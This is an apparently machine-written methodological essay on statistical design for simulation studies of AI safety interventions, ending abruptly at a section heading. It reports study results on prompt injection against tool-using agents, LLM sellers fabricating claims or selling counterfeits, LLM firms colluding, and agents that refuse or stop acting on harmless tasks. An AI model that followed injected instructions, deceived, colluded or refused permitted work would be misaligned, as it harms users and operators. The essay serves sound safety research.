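# Statistical rigor in simulation studies of AI safety interventions

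## What these simulations are and why an absent effect is hard to read

A simulation study of an AI safety mechanism is an experiment on a population of artificial agents that trade, cooperate or compete in a small simulated world. The researcher runs the simulation with and without the mechanism and compares how much harm occurs. Most of the mechanisms are institutional, such as random audits, suspensions, taxes, warnings and reputation scores. The aim is to learn whether a mechanism makes a whole group of agents safer, which a test of a single model cannot show.

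The agents are either scripted agents, which follow coded rules, or LLM agents, whose actions a large language model generates. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) simulates an economy of scripted agents with fixed characters (honest, opportunistic, deceptive or adversarial) and varies taxes, audits and temporary freezes on agents that misbehave. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o plays ten sellers and ten buyers in an online market. The study compares a market with only seller ratings to one that also has warrants, which are sums of money that a seller stakes on a claim and loses if a buyer proves the claim false.

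Simulation lets researchers run the same marketplace with and without audits while holding everything else fixed, which nobody can do with a real one. It also lets them test conditions that would be out of bounds with human subjects. Lei and colleagues, for example, put their sellers under debt crises and price wars to see whether they would cheat more. Researchers can also check sellers' claims against the truth in a simulation. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a reputation penalty for LLM merchants that make up product features. A real platform has only customer complaints to go on, some of them mistaken, but the simulation stores each product's true features, so the researchers could count every fabrication.

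### An invented market

In an invented example, with invented numbers, AI agents in a market carry out tasks for one another. A run is one complete execution of the simulation under one combination of settings, and each run has 100 tasks. With no safety mechanism on, 20% of tasks end in harm. The available mechanisms are random audits (A), a rule that suspends suspicious agents (B) and a shared reputation record (C). The people who would have to pay for them decided beforehand that a change of less than 3 percentage points in the harm rate would not change what they do, so 3 points is the smallest effect that matters.

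Each mechanism is a factor, something the experimenter varies, and has two levels, on and off. A cell is one combination of levels of all the factors, such as audits on, suspension off, and reputation record on. Three factors make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. An experiment on audits alone needs only two groups of runs, called arms, one with audits and one without.

Runs in the same cell give different results because chance settles which agents meet and which tasks the auditors pick. The program makes these random draws with a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and reusing a seed within a cell repeats the same draws. In the invented market, one run without mechanisms might end with 15 harmful tasks out of 100 and the next with 27. The standard deviation measures this scatter and is roughly the typical distance of a single run from the average over many runs. Here it is 6 percentage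 points, so in about two runs out of three, between 14% and 26% of tasks are harmful.

### Why LLM runs are few and hard to repeat

A scripted version of this market would cost next to nothing. Aiersilan and Savitt worked on an ordinary laptop, and their simulations repeat exactly from a given seed. (Exact repetition also needs the same program and the same numerical environment, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out.)

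Both advantages shrink with LLM agents. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and usually draws each token at random from a set of likely candidates. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026), a proposed standard for describing such simulations, lays out the steps that produce an agent's action. Code assembles a prompt from a persona, part of the agent's history and the state of the world. The model replies, and a parser extracts an action from the reply. Another rule covers replies that the parser cannot read.

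A model's output can vary even when a researcher sets the temperature, which governs how random the draw is, to zero so that the model always takes the most probable token. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens; at the 103rd, 992 continued with one token and 8 with another. The answers differed because the load on the server varied. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change the choice between two almost equally probable tokens. Code that keeps the order of addition constant made all 1,000 answers identical, though it took 42 seconds in a separate speed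 test, compared with 26 for the standard software. People who run a model on their own hardware can use this fix, but customers of a commercial service generally cannot, and setting a random seed does not remove this variation.

A change of one word in an agent's output can change its action, and everything after that then differs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) drew on 60,000 attempts at programming tasks and found that temperature zero never reduced the spread between runs and sometimes increased it. Both studies tested coding agents, but results seem unlikely to be steadier in a market, where each agent reacts to the others. Providers also update their models without announcing it. None of the 28 published LLM-agent simulations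 that Downes and colleagues reviewed recorded the identifier of the model build that produced its results.

Simulation runs can also be expensive. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to agents that must adapt to them, one run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus, so ten runs would cost about $500 to $1,500. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes a whole study that needed only a few dollars of model use because cheap surrogates replaced most of the LLM agents. Its stored decisions can be replayed exactly at no cost, but a replay repeats the same observation and doesn't increase the sample size.

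These simulations use small samples. Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times and describe such numbers as typical of LLM market simulations because the models are expensive to run. Cost cannot be the only reason, since Aiersilan and Savitt also used five seeds per setting, with scripted agents on a laptop. Downes and colleagues, relying on a single coder, found that 37% of the simulations they reviewed did not state the number of runs.

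### What five runs per arm can show

Suppose, in the invented market, that the experimenter tests audits with five runs on and five runs off. Each arm yields an average harm rate, and other seeds would have yielded somewhat different averages. The standard error measures how much an average would move in this way. For one arm it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, 6/√5, or about 2.7 points. The experimenter wants the difference between the arms, and since both averages are uncertain its standard error is larger:

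√(6²/5 + 6²/5) ≈ 3.8 points.

Suppose harm averages 20% without audits and 16% with them, an estimated reduction of 4 points, and the scatter within each arm is the usual 6 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With only ten runs, the interval extends about 2.3 standard errors to each side (with many runs, about 2). The standard error here is 3.8 points, so the interval extends roughly 9 points each way. Audits in the invented market might therefore do anything from preventing 13 harmful tasks in every 100 to causing 5 more.

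The p-value is another way to express the same uncertainty. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of a decade of statistical reform, Patra and Jha (2026) define it as the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. For the invented result, it is about 0.32. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not.

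A false positive is a significant result for a mechanism that does nothing. The 0.05 threshold limits the rate of these errors to 5% if the experimenter fixed the plan in advance. A false negative is a non-significant result for a mechanism that works. No convention limits the rate of these errors, which depends on the size of the effect, the scatter and the number of runs. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. With five runs per arm, the invented experiment has about 11% power for an effect of 3 points, the smallest that matters. It has about 55% power for an effect of 9 points, so audits that cut harm in the market by almost half, from 20% to 11%, would go undetected in nearly half of such experiments.

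In Lei and colleagues' simulated market, counterfeit sales averaged 45.8 per run with ratings alone (standard deviation 21.5) and 14.0 with warrants added (standard deviation 9.4). Five runs are enough to detect a gap this large. The reported figures imply a 95% interval for the reduction of roughly 6 to 58 counterfeits, which is wide but well above zero. When the sellers also received messages about a price war, the averages were 9.8 without warrants and 8.0 with them (standard deviations 6.6 and 7.8). Lei and colleagues conclude that price-war pressure weakens the warrants, but the interval for that comparison runs from about 9 more counterfeits per run to about 12 fewer, and a drop of 9.8 would leave none. The warrants may have failed under a price war, or they may have worked about as well as under the other two kinds of pressure, where counterfeits fell to 0.0 and 1.0 per run. Lei and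 colleagues call their results directional evidence, which is fair for the large effect but too generous for the price-war comparison.

### Four explanations of a non-significant result

As Patra and Jha stress, a nonsignificant result does not mean there is no effect. It has four possible explanations, each from a different stage of the work.

The effect may be negligible. Readers tend to assume this, but showing it requires an interval narrow enough to exclude every effect that would matter. In the invented market, those are effects of 3 points or more in either direction. Five runs per arm give an interval of 9 points in either direction, so even an observed difference of exactly zero would not show that the effect is negligible. The experimenter sets the smallest effect that matters before the first run, then uses an equivalence test in the final analysis to check whether the data rule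 out effects of that size.

An effect may appear absent because the estimate is imprecise. Aiersilan and Savitt report a companion experiment in which Claude models received adversarial instructions over 54 episodes. None of the 19 statistical comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which they interpret as robust alignment. But they acknowledge that tight budgets kept the LLM samples small and the power low, and with low power, 19 non-significant results are about what one would expect whether or not the models were robust. Downes and colleagues interpreted a similar outcome more carefully. They reimplemented a published simulation in several variants, with 20 runs of each. In the baseline, 35% of runs settled on a particular convention, with an interval from 18% to 57%. Most variants did not differ detectably from the baseline, and they wrote that real differences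 might be too small for their experiment to detect. Researchers can address imprecision by calculating, before the experiment, how many runs they need.

An intervention may show no effect because the simulation gave it no way to change the outcome. Aiersilan and Savitt raised the share of expected harm that agents had to pay for from nothing to all of it, in six steps. Toxicity, measured as the average estimated probability that an accepted interaction is harmful, was 0.3150 at every step, with the same standard deviation to four decimals, while total welfare fell from 262 to −68. Random noise does not produce such uniform figures. The agents were charged, but their scripts did not make them change their behavior when they lost money, so harm could not change, however many runs were done. Audits also had almost no effect. Toxicity was 0.2985 with no audits and 0.2998 with half of all interactions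 audited. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that deterrence may already be saturated at low audit rates, but toxicity was just as low with no audits at all. Their remark elsewhere that the agents treat such measures as mere accounting penalties explains this better. Checking the simulation before the main experiment, including with a positive control (a change known to affect the outcome), addresses this problem.

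An intervention may appear to have no effect because it reduces harm in some conditions and increases it in others. Suppose that in the invented market, audits lower harm from 20% to 15% when the suspension rule is off, but raise it from 15% to 20% when the rule is on, because they produce false alarms and the rule then removes honest agents. Averaged over both settings, the effect of audits is zero, and more runs would only make that estimate more precise. To detect the opposing effects, the experimenter has to run all four combinations of audits and suspension and estimate their interaction, which is how much the effect of one changes when the other is switched on.

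## Choosing the claim, the outcome and the smallest effect that matters

The experimenter must define "work" before the question "Do audits work?" can have a numerical answer. For the invented market, the experimenter could ask how much random audits change the number of harmful tasks per 100 offered, averaged over runs with a stated mix of agents, when the suspension rule and the reputation record are off. Statisticians call a quantity specified to this degree an estimand. The estimand checklist that *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) adapts from clinical-trial guidance has five entries: the population, the treatment, the outcome, the summary (usually a difference between averages), and how to handle events after the start that change what the outcome means.

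In a simulation the population consists of scenarios and the agents in them, and the effect is an average:

effect = average over scenarios s of [μ_on(s) − μ_off(s)]

Here μ_on(s) is the mean harm rate we would get from a very large number of runs of scenario s with audits on, and μ_off(s) is the same with audits off. The weights in this average can change the conclusion. Suppose that in the invented market audits lower the harm rate by 8 points when many agents are dishonest and do nothing when most are honest. If both scenarios have equal weight, the effect is 4 points, which is above the 3-point threshold for an effect that matters. If only one market in ten has many dishonest agents and the scenarios are weighted accordingly, the effect is 0.8 points, which is below the threshold.

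The two arms must also differ only in the mechanism. Aiersilan and Savitt report that toxicity was 0.300 both under strict governance and without governance, but their strict scenario had seven agents, including one adversary, while the ungoverned one had five and no adversary, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules. A mechanism can also change something else, as when a warning lengthens every prompt. Zhang counts such overhead as part of the treatment if the question is whether to deploy the whole package. An experimenter who wants to know whether the warning's wording matters needs a different control, such as neutral text of the same length.

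Experimenters have to decide beforehand how to score runs that are suspended, crash or exhaust their budget. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) shows how such failures can otherwise distort results. It uses Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 cases in which an agent with an ordinary task also encounters a tool that carries an attacker's instruction. In four runs the model server rejected every request, but the benchmark has only two verdicts, so the reported attack success rate was 0%. Partial failures can also hide a real difference. One defence appeared to leave the attack success rate of the model Mistral-Nemo-12B unchanged, at 30.0% against 30.5%, but the server had rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 defended cases. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, attack success rose from 30.3% to 35.6% with the defence. Bounite and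 Iklassov therefore score failed runs as inconclusive and report the share of such runs beside the result.

Zhang explains that comparing runs in which the mechanism acted with runs in which it didn't act does not give a causal estimate, because the agents' own behavior determines which group a run falls into. In the invented market, the suspension rule fires mostly in runs that happen to have a lot of dishonest activity. Those runs could show more harm than the runs without a suspension even if every suspension prevented some harm.

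### Harm per transaction and harm in total

Dividing harm by the number of accepted transactions creates the same problem in a less obvious way, because the mechanism can change which transactions take place. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) points out that an intervention changes an agent's later actions and the situations it encounters, and therefore the number of later opportunities to intervene.

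Suppose agents in the invented market may decline tasks. When no mechanism is active, they accept all 100 tasks. Audits make them warier of accepting tasks, and the suspension rule removes some honest agents as well as dishonest ones.

| Invented market, per run | No mechanism | Audits on | Suspension on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks offered | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks accepted | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Harmful tasks | 20 | 12 | 12 |
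| Harm per accepted task | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| Harm per task offered | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Tasks completed without harm | 80 | 48 | 38 |

Audits do not change the proportion of accepted tasks that are harmful, and suspension raises it, but each prevents 8 harmful tasks per 100 offered. Both calculations are correct. A trader deciding whether to accept the next task cares about the risk of that task, which audits have not changed, while an operator who has to compensate victims cares about the total. For a mechanism that acts on a whole market, the total is usually the better main outcome. Dividing it by a number the mechanism cannot change, such as tasks offered, keeps it comparable between arms.

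A low total can also mislead by hiding another kind of failure. Fortune (2026) described simulated societies run by different language models. The one run by GPT-5-mini recorded two crimes, against 683 in the one run by Gemini, but it lasted seven days instead of fifteen because its agents neglected their own survival. The shorter run explains little of the gap, which is still about 0.3 crimes a day against 46. But few people would call a society safe if its members died early, and detecting that failure requires a second outcome, such as survival.

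### Harm that falls because agents stop acting

Agent Security Bench counts an attack as failed unless the attacker's goal appears in the record of the run, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. Bounite and Iklassov tested three defences on six agents and found that attack success fell by more than a change of random seed could explain in four of the eighteen combinations. In these four, between 35% and 69% of the stopped attacks ended without the agent using any of its tools.

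The largest decrease in overall attack success, 26 points, came from wrapping a warning around the task given to Mistral-Nemo-12B. The share of cases in which this agent used a tool fell from 94.6% to 40.8%, and attack success among those cases fell from 32.8% to 11.9%. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall attack success of about 31% before and 5% after. If the agent had become less active but no more careful, overall attack success would have fallen to 40.8% × 32.8%, or about 13%, so inactivity alone accounts for about 18 of the 26 points. Inactivity accounts for the whole decrease with another defence, which puts markers around the user's task. With this defence, Qwen3.5-9B used tools in 44.2% of cases instead of 80.8%, and when it used them, attacks succeeded slightly more often than before (26.0% against 24.5%).

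Bounite and Iklassov recommend reporting the share of cases with a tool call and the attack success rate among those cases. Both are useful, but Zhang's objection applies to the second because the agent's behavior determines which cases are counted. If the warning leads an agent to give up on the confusing cases, attacks on the remaining ones may fail more often even if the agent's judgment has not improved. Keeping the attack success rate over all cases as the main outcome is safer, with the other two figures used to explain it.

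Inaction is sometimes right, because a careful agent declines a dangerous request. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates careful refusal from failure to act by labelling an agent's next step on a phone as a safe action, an unsafe action or nothing useful. Safe actions include refusing and asking the user first. AutoGLM 9B and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the unsafe action about equally often, in 9.5% and 10.4% of cases, but Gemini took the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in 19.0%. AutoGLM did nothing useful in most of its remaining cases.

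Another approach is to pair every risky task with a harmless twin, where refusing counts as a failure. *SEAM* (2026) did this for agents that operate a computer. All five configurations of proprietary models carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of risky tasks, but three completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless twins. GPT-6.1-sol at low effort carried out the harm in 3.6% of risky tasks and completed 83.6% of the harmless twins, so an agent can rarely do harm and still complete most harmless tasks.

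Any report on a safety mechanism should therefore include task completion alongside harm. The warning that protected Llama-3.1-8B in Bounite and Iklassov's experiment also cut the model's success rate at the user's task from 50.5% to 17.0%. A combined outcome that counts only tasks completed without a violation, as in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), stops idle agents from scoring well, but it can hide what changed. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail lowered unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3% and left safe successes at 62.2%. It turned one unsafe run into a safe success, halted another unsafe run, and halted one run that had previously succeeded. The percentages fit a total of 45 runs, so the result depends on only three of them. For the invented market, it would be enough to report how many of every 100 tasks offered were completed without harm, completed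 with harm, and not completed.

### Outcomes with no room to move

Mistral-Nemo-12B completed 2.3% of its tasks with and without the warning, but that rate was too low for the comparison to reveal whether the warning made the agent less able to complete tasks. Low harm rates create the same problem. If only 2% of tasks in the invented market ended in harm without any mechanism, even a perfect mechanism could lower the rate by only 2 percentage points, so no experiment could find a reduction of 3 points. Scores near 100% limit improvement in the same way, since a score of 99% can rise by only 1 point.

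A few runs with every mechanism off will show the baseline outcome. If it is close to a limit, the experimenter can make the scenario harder, for instance by adding dishonest agents, but the claim is then about a harder market. If a harm is rare but a single incident would be a disaster, reducing its rate from 2% to 1% may matter a great deal. The smallest effect that matters then has to be a fraction of a percentage point, which takes far more simulated tasks to detect.

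### Setting the smallest effect that matters

The smallest effect that matters depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. Suppose that in the invented market audits cost $600 for every 100 tasks offered and a harmful task costs the operators $200. Audits cover their cost if they prevent at least 600/200 = 3 harmful tasks per 100, which gives the example's threshold of 3 points. If audits also drove away 5 harmless tasks per 100 offered, each worth $40, the total cost would be $800 and the threshold would be 4 points. The operators in the example expect no such loss, so they choose 3.

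The threshold is in raw units, harmful tasks per 100 offered, because the costs are also in raw units. It has to use the same denominator as the outcome, because 3 harmful tasks per 100 accepted is a different quantity from 3 per 100 offered once agents start to decline tasks. An experimenter without a client can state a plausible range for the cost of a harmful task and give the threshold at each end. The budget should not determine the threshold, because the effect that ten affordable runs can detect is unrelated to the effect that would change anyone's mind. The threshold should also be set before the results are known, because one picked afterwards can make almost any effect look important or negligible.

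Patra and Jha give the example of a school district considering a reading app. The district decides in advance that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the licences and the teachers' time. This threshold is also based on costs, but it is in standardised units, which are unsuitable for simulations even though they work for pupils.

### Why Cohen's d misleads in simulations

Cohen's d is the usual standardised effect size:

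d = (mean with the mechanism − mean without it) / standard deviation

By convention, a standardized effect size of 0.8 counts as large. In the school example, the denominator is the spread of scores among children, which stays much the same from one study to the next. In a simulation, it is usually the spread between seeds, which depends on how long the experimenter runs each simulation.

Suppose audits in the invented market prevent 3 harmful tasks in every 100, an effect of 3 percentage points. With 100 tasks per run, the standard deviation is 6 points, so d = 0.5. If each run is 25 times as long and successive stretches of 100 tasks behave like independent runs, the standard deviation falls by a factor of √25 to 1.2 points. d then rises to 2.5, even though audits prevent the same share of harmful tasks. The standard deviation would shrink more slowly if there were lasting differences between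 runs, such as an unusually dishonest population in one of them. Adding agents can have the same effect as lengthening runs.

The very large values of d in this literature seem to result from such averaging. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, simulated 80 networked agents influenced by messages that an LLM helped to design, with and without rules that screen the messages. Over five seeds per condition, the rules raised a composite score for ethical cooperation from 0.650 to 0.737 (d = 4.9) and a score for epistemic integrity from 0.965 to 0.997 (d = 10.0). The second change is less than half the size of the first, but its d is twice as large because integrity was close to its ceiling and varied by only about 0.003 between seeds, against about 0.018 for the composite. These values show only that the differences were large compared with the noise,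 although De Curtò and de Zarzà call such values "overwhelming practical effects". With the rules, the cooperation rate itself fell from 0.860 to 0.761, a drop that readers can judge without any conversion. Aiersilan and Savitt's d of 11.30, for letting agents adapt which interactions they accept, needs the same caution; the 34% drop in toxicity that they report with it is more informative.

*Institutional AI* (2026) simulates competing firms run by LLM agents that may collude. It too calls its effects large because d exceeds 0.8, but it also reports that severe collusion fell from 50.0% of runs to 5.6% under a system of public rules and sanctions. Adding these rates is a simple improvement, because a regulator could act on them.

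Standardised units are still useful for planning, because the number of runs a study needs depends on the ratio of the effect to the scatter. The experimenter should start from the raw threshold and convert it to standardised units. *AgentCity* (2026), a simulated economy of 200 agents, states only that ten seeds per cell give 80% power for d of at least 1.5. In the invented market, a d of 1.5 would be 9 points, three times the smallest effect that matters.

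### Do p-values belong in simulation studies?

Some ecologists would go further and drop significance tests from simulation studies altogether. White, Rassweiler and colleagues gave two reasons in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* (2014). First, extra runs take so little effort that anyone can get as small a p-value as they like by adding more. Second, the null hypothesis of no difference is false from the start because the programmer gave the model different settings, so a non-significant result only means that there were too few runs.

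White and colleagues' main example is a model of a rocky reef with lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed. Marzloff and colleagues ran 8,000 simulations of it to compare three formulas for how lobster predation responds to the supply of prey. The test had nearly 24,000 degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of information) and gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. Marzloff and colleagues set that result aside, looked at the output and concluded that the formula made little difference. If their test statistic of 67.5 is an ordinary F statistic, the choice of formula accounted for about 0.6% of the variation, which supports their conclusion. White and colleagues agreed with ignoring the p-value, but thought the modellers should have decided beforehand how large a difference would matter ecologically and then measured the difference, instead of judging it by eye.

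The first premise holds for models that take little compute to run. With scripted agents in the invented market, about 28,000 runs per arm would typically make a difference of 0.1 percentage points, or one harmful task in a thousand, significant. The premise fails for LLM agents, which take much more compute. Even on their own hardware, Bounite and Iklassov needed 8 to 38 GPU-hours to compare a defended and an undefended agent, running each eight times on the 400 cases. Researchers may also do too few runs when each takes little compute. Secchi and Seri reviewed agent-based models in research on organisations and found most of the studies underpowered and only some overpowered. With five runs per arm, noise is a serious rival explanation for any difference, and a significance test is meant to rule it out.

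The second premise is mistaken because different settings don't always produce different outcomes. In the reef example, White and colleagues had independent grounds for expecting a difference, because earlier mathematical work had shown that the three formulas produce different dynamics. But changing a factor that has no connection to the outcome leaves the outcome the same. The charge for harm in Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation had no such connection, so the null hypothesis was true and failing to reject it was no error. The case is less clear-cut for LLM agents, because almost any change to a prompt will change some action, which makes an effect of exactly zero unlikely. But nobody can tell the direction of the effect from the code, so a test still helps to establish whether a warning reduces or increases harm.

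*Inferential Statistics and Simulation Generated Samples* (Hofmann, Meyer-Nieberg and Uhlig, 2018) raises a different objection. In its example, a barber observes a trial employee for one day, builds a queueing model from that day's data, runs it 1,000 times and gets a p-value of 0.001 in favour of hiring. If the day was unusual, all 1,000 runs repeat its bias. Reporting an effect size or a confidence interval from the same runs would not help, because it would be just as biased. The objection is right for claims about the world outside the model. For a claim about the simulated market, more runs add information until the average is known as precisely as needed. The paper also describes a case where tests on enormous samples make sense even though the null hypothesis is false. Programs that generate random numbers are never truly random, and testers use up to 100 million draws to find out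 whether the flaws are detectable.

Effect size should still take priority despite these objections. An experimenter should first report the difference in raw units with its interval, then compare it with the threshold fixed beforehand. A p-value can accompany them as a check against noise. Very large samples are then no longer a problem. In the invented market, 28,000 runs per arm and an observed reduction of 0.1 points would give a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.2 points, which is borderline statistically significant but far below the 3 points that would justify paying for audits.

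## Testing mechanisms together with a full factorial design

An operator considering audits is usually considering other safeguards too, and the effect of audits may depend on which others are running. A full factorial design measures this dependence by running every combination of levels, which is eight cells in the invented market. The experimenter runs each cell the same number of times and analyses all the cells together.

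### Eight cells and seven effects

Suppose that audits (A) and the suspension rule (B) catch the same dishonest agents in the invented market, so having both is no better than having either. The reputation record (C) lowers harm by 2 points whether or not A and B are on. The table shows the true harm rate in each cell. In it, −1 means a mechanism is off, +1 means it is on, and x_A·x_B is the product of the codes for A and B.

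| Mechanisms on | x_A | x_B | x_C | x_A·x_B | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 20% |
| A | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 12% |
| B | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 12% |
| A and B | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 12% |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 18% |
| A and C | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 10% |
| B and C | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 10% |
| A, B and C | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 10% |

The main effect of A is the mean of the four cells with A on minus the mean of the four with A off:

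(12 + 12 + 10 + 10)/4 − (20 + 12 + 18 + 10)/4 = 11 − 15 = −4 points.

The interaction of A and B is the effect of A when B is on minus the effect of A when B is off, averaging over C in both cases:

(11 − 11) − (11 − 19) = +8 points.

Calculating the interaction from the effect of B gives the same number. The plus sign means that harm with both mechanisms on is higher than it would be if their separate effects added. Many textbooks instead take the mean of the cells where x_A·x_B is +1 and subtract the mean of those where it is −1, which gives half as much, +4. A report should therefore state which definition it uses.

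The eight cells yield seven effects: three main effects, three interactions between pairs, and a three-way interaction, which is the change in the A-by-B interaction when C is switched on (zero here). Testing all seven also means seven chances of a false positive. A regression estimates them together:

harm = β₀ + β_A·x_A + β_B·x_B + β_C·x_C + β_AB·x_A·x_B + β_AC·x_A·x_C + β_BC·x_B·x_C + β_ABC·x_A·x_B·x_C + noise

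Switching a mechanism on changes its code from −1 to +1, a difference of two, so a main effect is twice its coefficient. For the same reason, a two-way interaction is four times its coefficient and a three-way interaction is eight times its coefficient. In the invented market, β₀ is 13, the average of all the cells. β_A and β_B are each −2, β_C is −1, β_AB is +2, and the other coefficients are zero. For the cell with every mechanism off, the coefficients give 13 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 20.

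### Adding or removing one mechanism at a time

Most studies of combined safeguards run fewer cells than a full factorial design. Some only compare each mechanism alone with a baseline that has none. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested five mechanisms this way on LLM agents playing 1,535 short games, and measured how often the agents chose what was best for the group. The rate was 0.62 without a mechanism. Contracts raised it by 0.03 and a mediator by 0.31. These gains cannot simply be added to predict the effect of a combination, because the mediator alone brings the rate to 0.93, which leaves room for a further gain of at most 0.07.

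Other studies use ablation, removing one component at a time from the complete system. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) plans to disable permission filtering, validation and confirmation in turn, and to treat each difference as that layer's contribution. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack an agent. The developers of 16 of these defences had attributed effects to components by removing or isolating them. Only one defence had been tested with every subset of its layers.

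In the invented market, with the reputation record off, the two procedures give opposite answers. Adding either audits or the suspension rule to an unprotected market cuts harm from 20% to 12%, so each appears to reduce harm by 8 percentage points. Removing either from a market that has both leaves harm at 12%, so each appears to have no effect. An experimenter who added the two reductions together would wrongly expect 4% harm with both mechanisms on, and one who relied on the ablation and removed both would raise harm back to 20%.

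*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested all eight combinations of three defences for tool-using agents on 1,167 cases. Confinement blocks calls that untrusted text may have influenced, an authority check compares a call's effects with what the user asked for, and an adaptation step mainly reduces needless refusals. On the cases from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time with no defence, 33.3% with adaptation alone, and never with the other six combinations. Removing one defence at a time from the full system would therefore have shown no contribution from any of them to preventing these attacks. Testing each defence alone would have made confinement and the authority check each appear responsible for the entire reduction. The reported rates imply a main effect of about −18 percentage points for each of these two defences and an interaction of about +35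 points between them.

The factorial also showed that confinement reduced task completion on AgentDojo only when the authority check was absent. The agent completed 76.8% of its tasks with no defence and 13.6% with confinement alone, a drop of 63 points. It completed 64.6% with the check alone and 65.2% with both, because the system can restore a blocked call that passes the check.

Li and colleagues' claim that the authority check provides most of the security is better supported by the PASB benchmark than by AgentDojo. On PASB, no attack succeeded in the four cells with the check, while between 31.0% and 41.4% succeeded in the four cells without it. The AgentDojo results cannot support the claim because confinement did as well as the check there.

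Two mechanisms can also work only in combination. Audits might identify dishonest agents without penalising them, while a suspension rule has no effect until audits identify someone to suspend. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a factorial design because studies that vary one factor at a time cannot reveal such a dependence. In a well-known industrial case, engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF had planned to compare four runs of a standard bearing cage with four of a cheaper one. The statistician Christer Hellstrand showed them how to vary heat treatment and ring shape as well within the same eight runs. The cage made little difference, but the relative life of the bearings was 18 with neither of the other changes, 21 with only the new heat treatment, 23 with only the new ring shape and 106 with both.

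Main effects alone do not distinguish these situations. In the three versions of the invented market below, audits and suspension each have a main effect of −4 points:

| Harm rate in the invented market | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Main effect of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B overlap | 20% | 12% | 12% | 12% | −4 | +8 |
| A and B add up | 20% | 16% | 16% | 12% | −4 | 0 |
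| A and B need each other | 20% | 20% | 20% | 12% | −4 | −8 |

### Which effect answers which question

*Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Kahan, Hall and colleagues, 2023), a reporting guideline for clinical trials, lists three ways to measure the effect of A. Researchers can compare A alone with nothing, A plus B with B alone, or everyone with A with everyone without it. In the overlapping market, these comparisons give effects of −8, 0 and −4 points, respectively.

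An operator choosing a first safeguard needs the −8. An operator who already runs the suspension rule needs the 0, whether deciding to add audits or to drop them to save money. The −4 is an average over markets with and without suspension, so it isn't the effect in any single market. Kahan and colleagues consider such averages less useful than the other two effects for most trials that test two treatments at once, because the averages seldom match how people use the treatments. An average is reasonable for someone who must decide on audits without knowing whether suspension will be on, if its weights reflect how likely that is.

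An operator choosing a package should compare the individual cells rather than the main effects. Suppose the suspension rule costs the same as audits, $600 for every 100 tasks, and a harmful task still costs $200. Either mechanism alone prevents 8 harmful tasks, worth $1,600, for a net gain of $1,000. Using both costs $1,200 and still prevents only 8, so the net gain falls to $400. An operator who bought every mechanism with a main effect beyond 3 points would buy both and spend the extra $600 without preventing any more harmful tasks.

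### What "off" means

All these comparisons depend on what happens when a mechanism is off. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş studied this on BARBICAN, a gateway developed in their own group that screens an agent's inputs in stages. In their benchmark of 25,000 prompts, the early stages sent 7,453 borderline prompts to a classifier. Switching the classifier off changed 674 of the gateway's final decisions if those prompts continued as allowed, 135 if they stayed unresolved and were blocked by default, and 12 if the gateway's built-in fallback treated them as malicious, a 56-fold range in the classifier's apparent contribution.

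They also kept the classifier in place and fixed its answer, first at "malicious" and then at "benign". Only 152 decisions differed between the two settings, so no classifier in that position could have changed more than that. Fixing a component's answer isolates the influence of the answer, whereas removing the component can also change the path of everything that would have passed through it.

This ambiguity remains in a factorial design, because every effect is a difference between on and off. In the invented market, "suspension off" could mean that suspicious agents keep trading or that they wait for a human reviewer. The experimenter should choose the version that matches what the operator would do without the rule, and use it in all four cells where the rule is off.

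### More precision from the same runs

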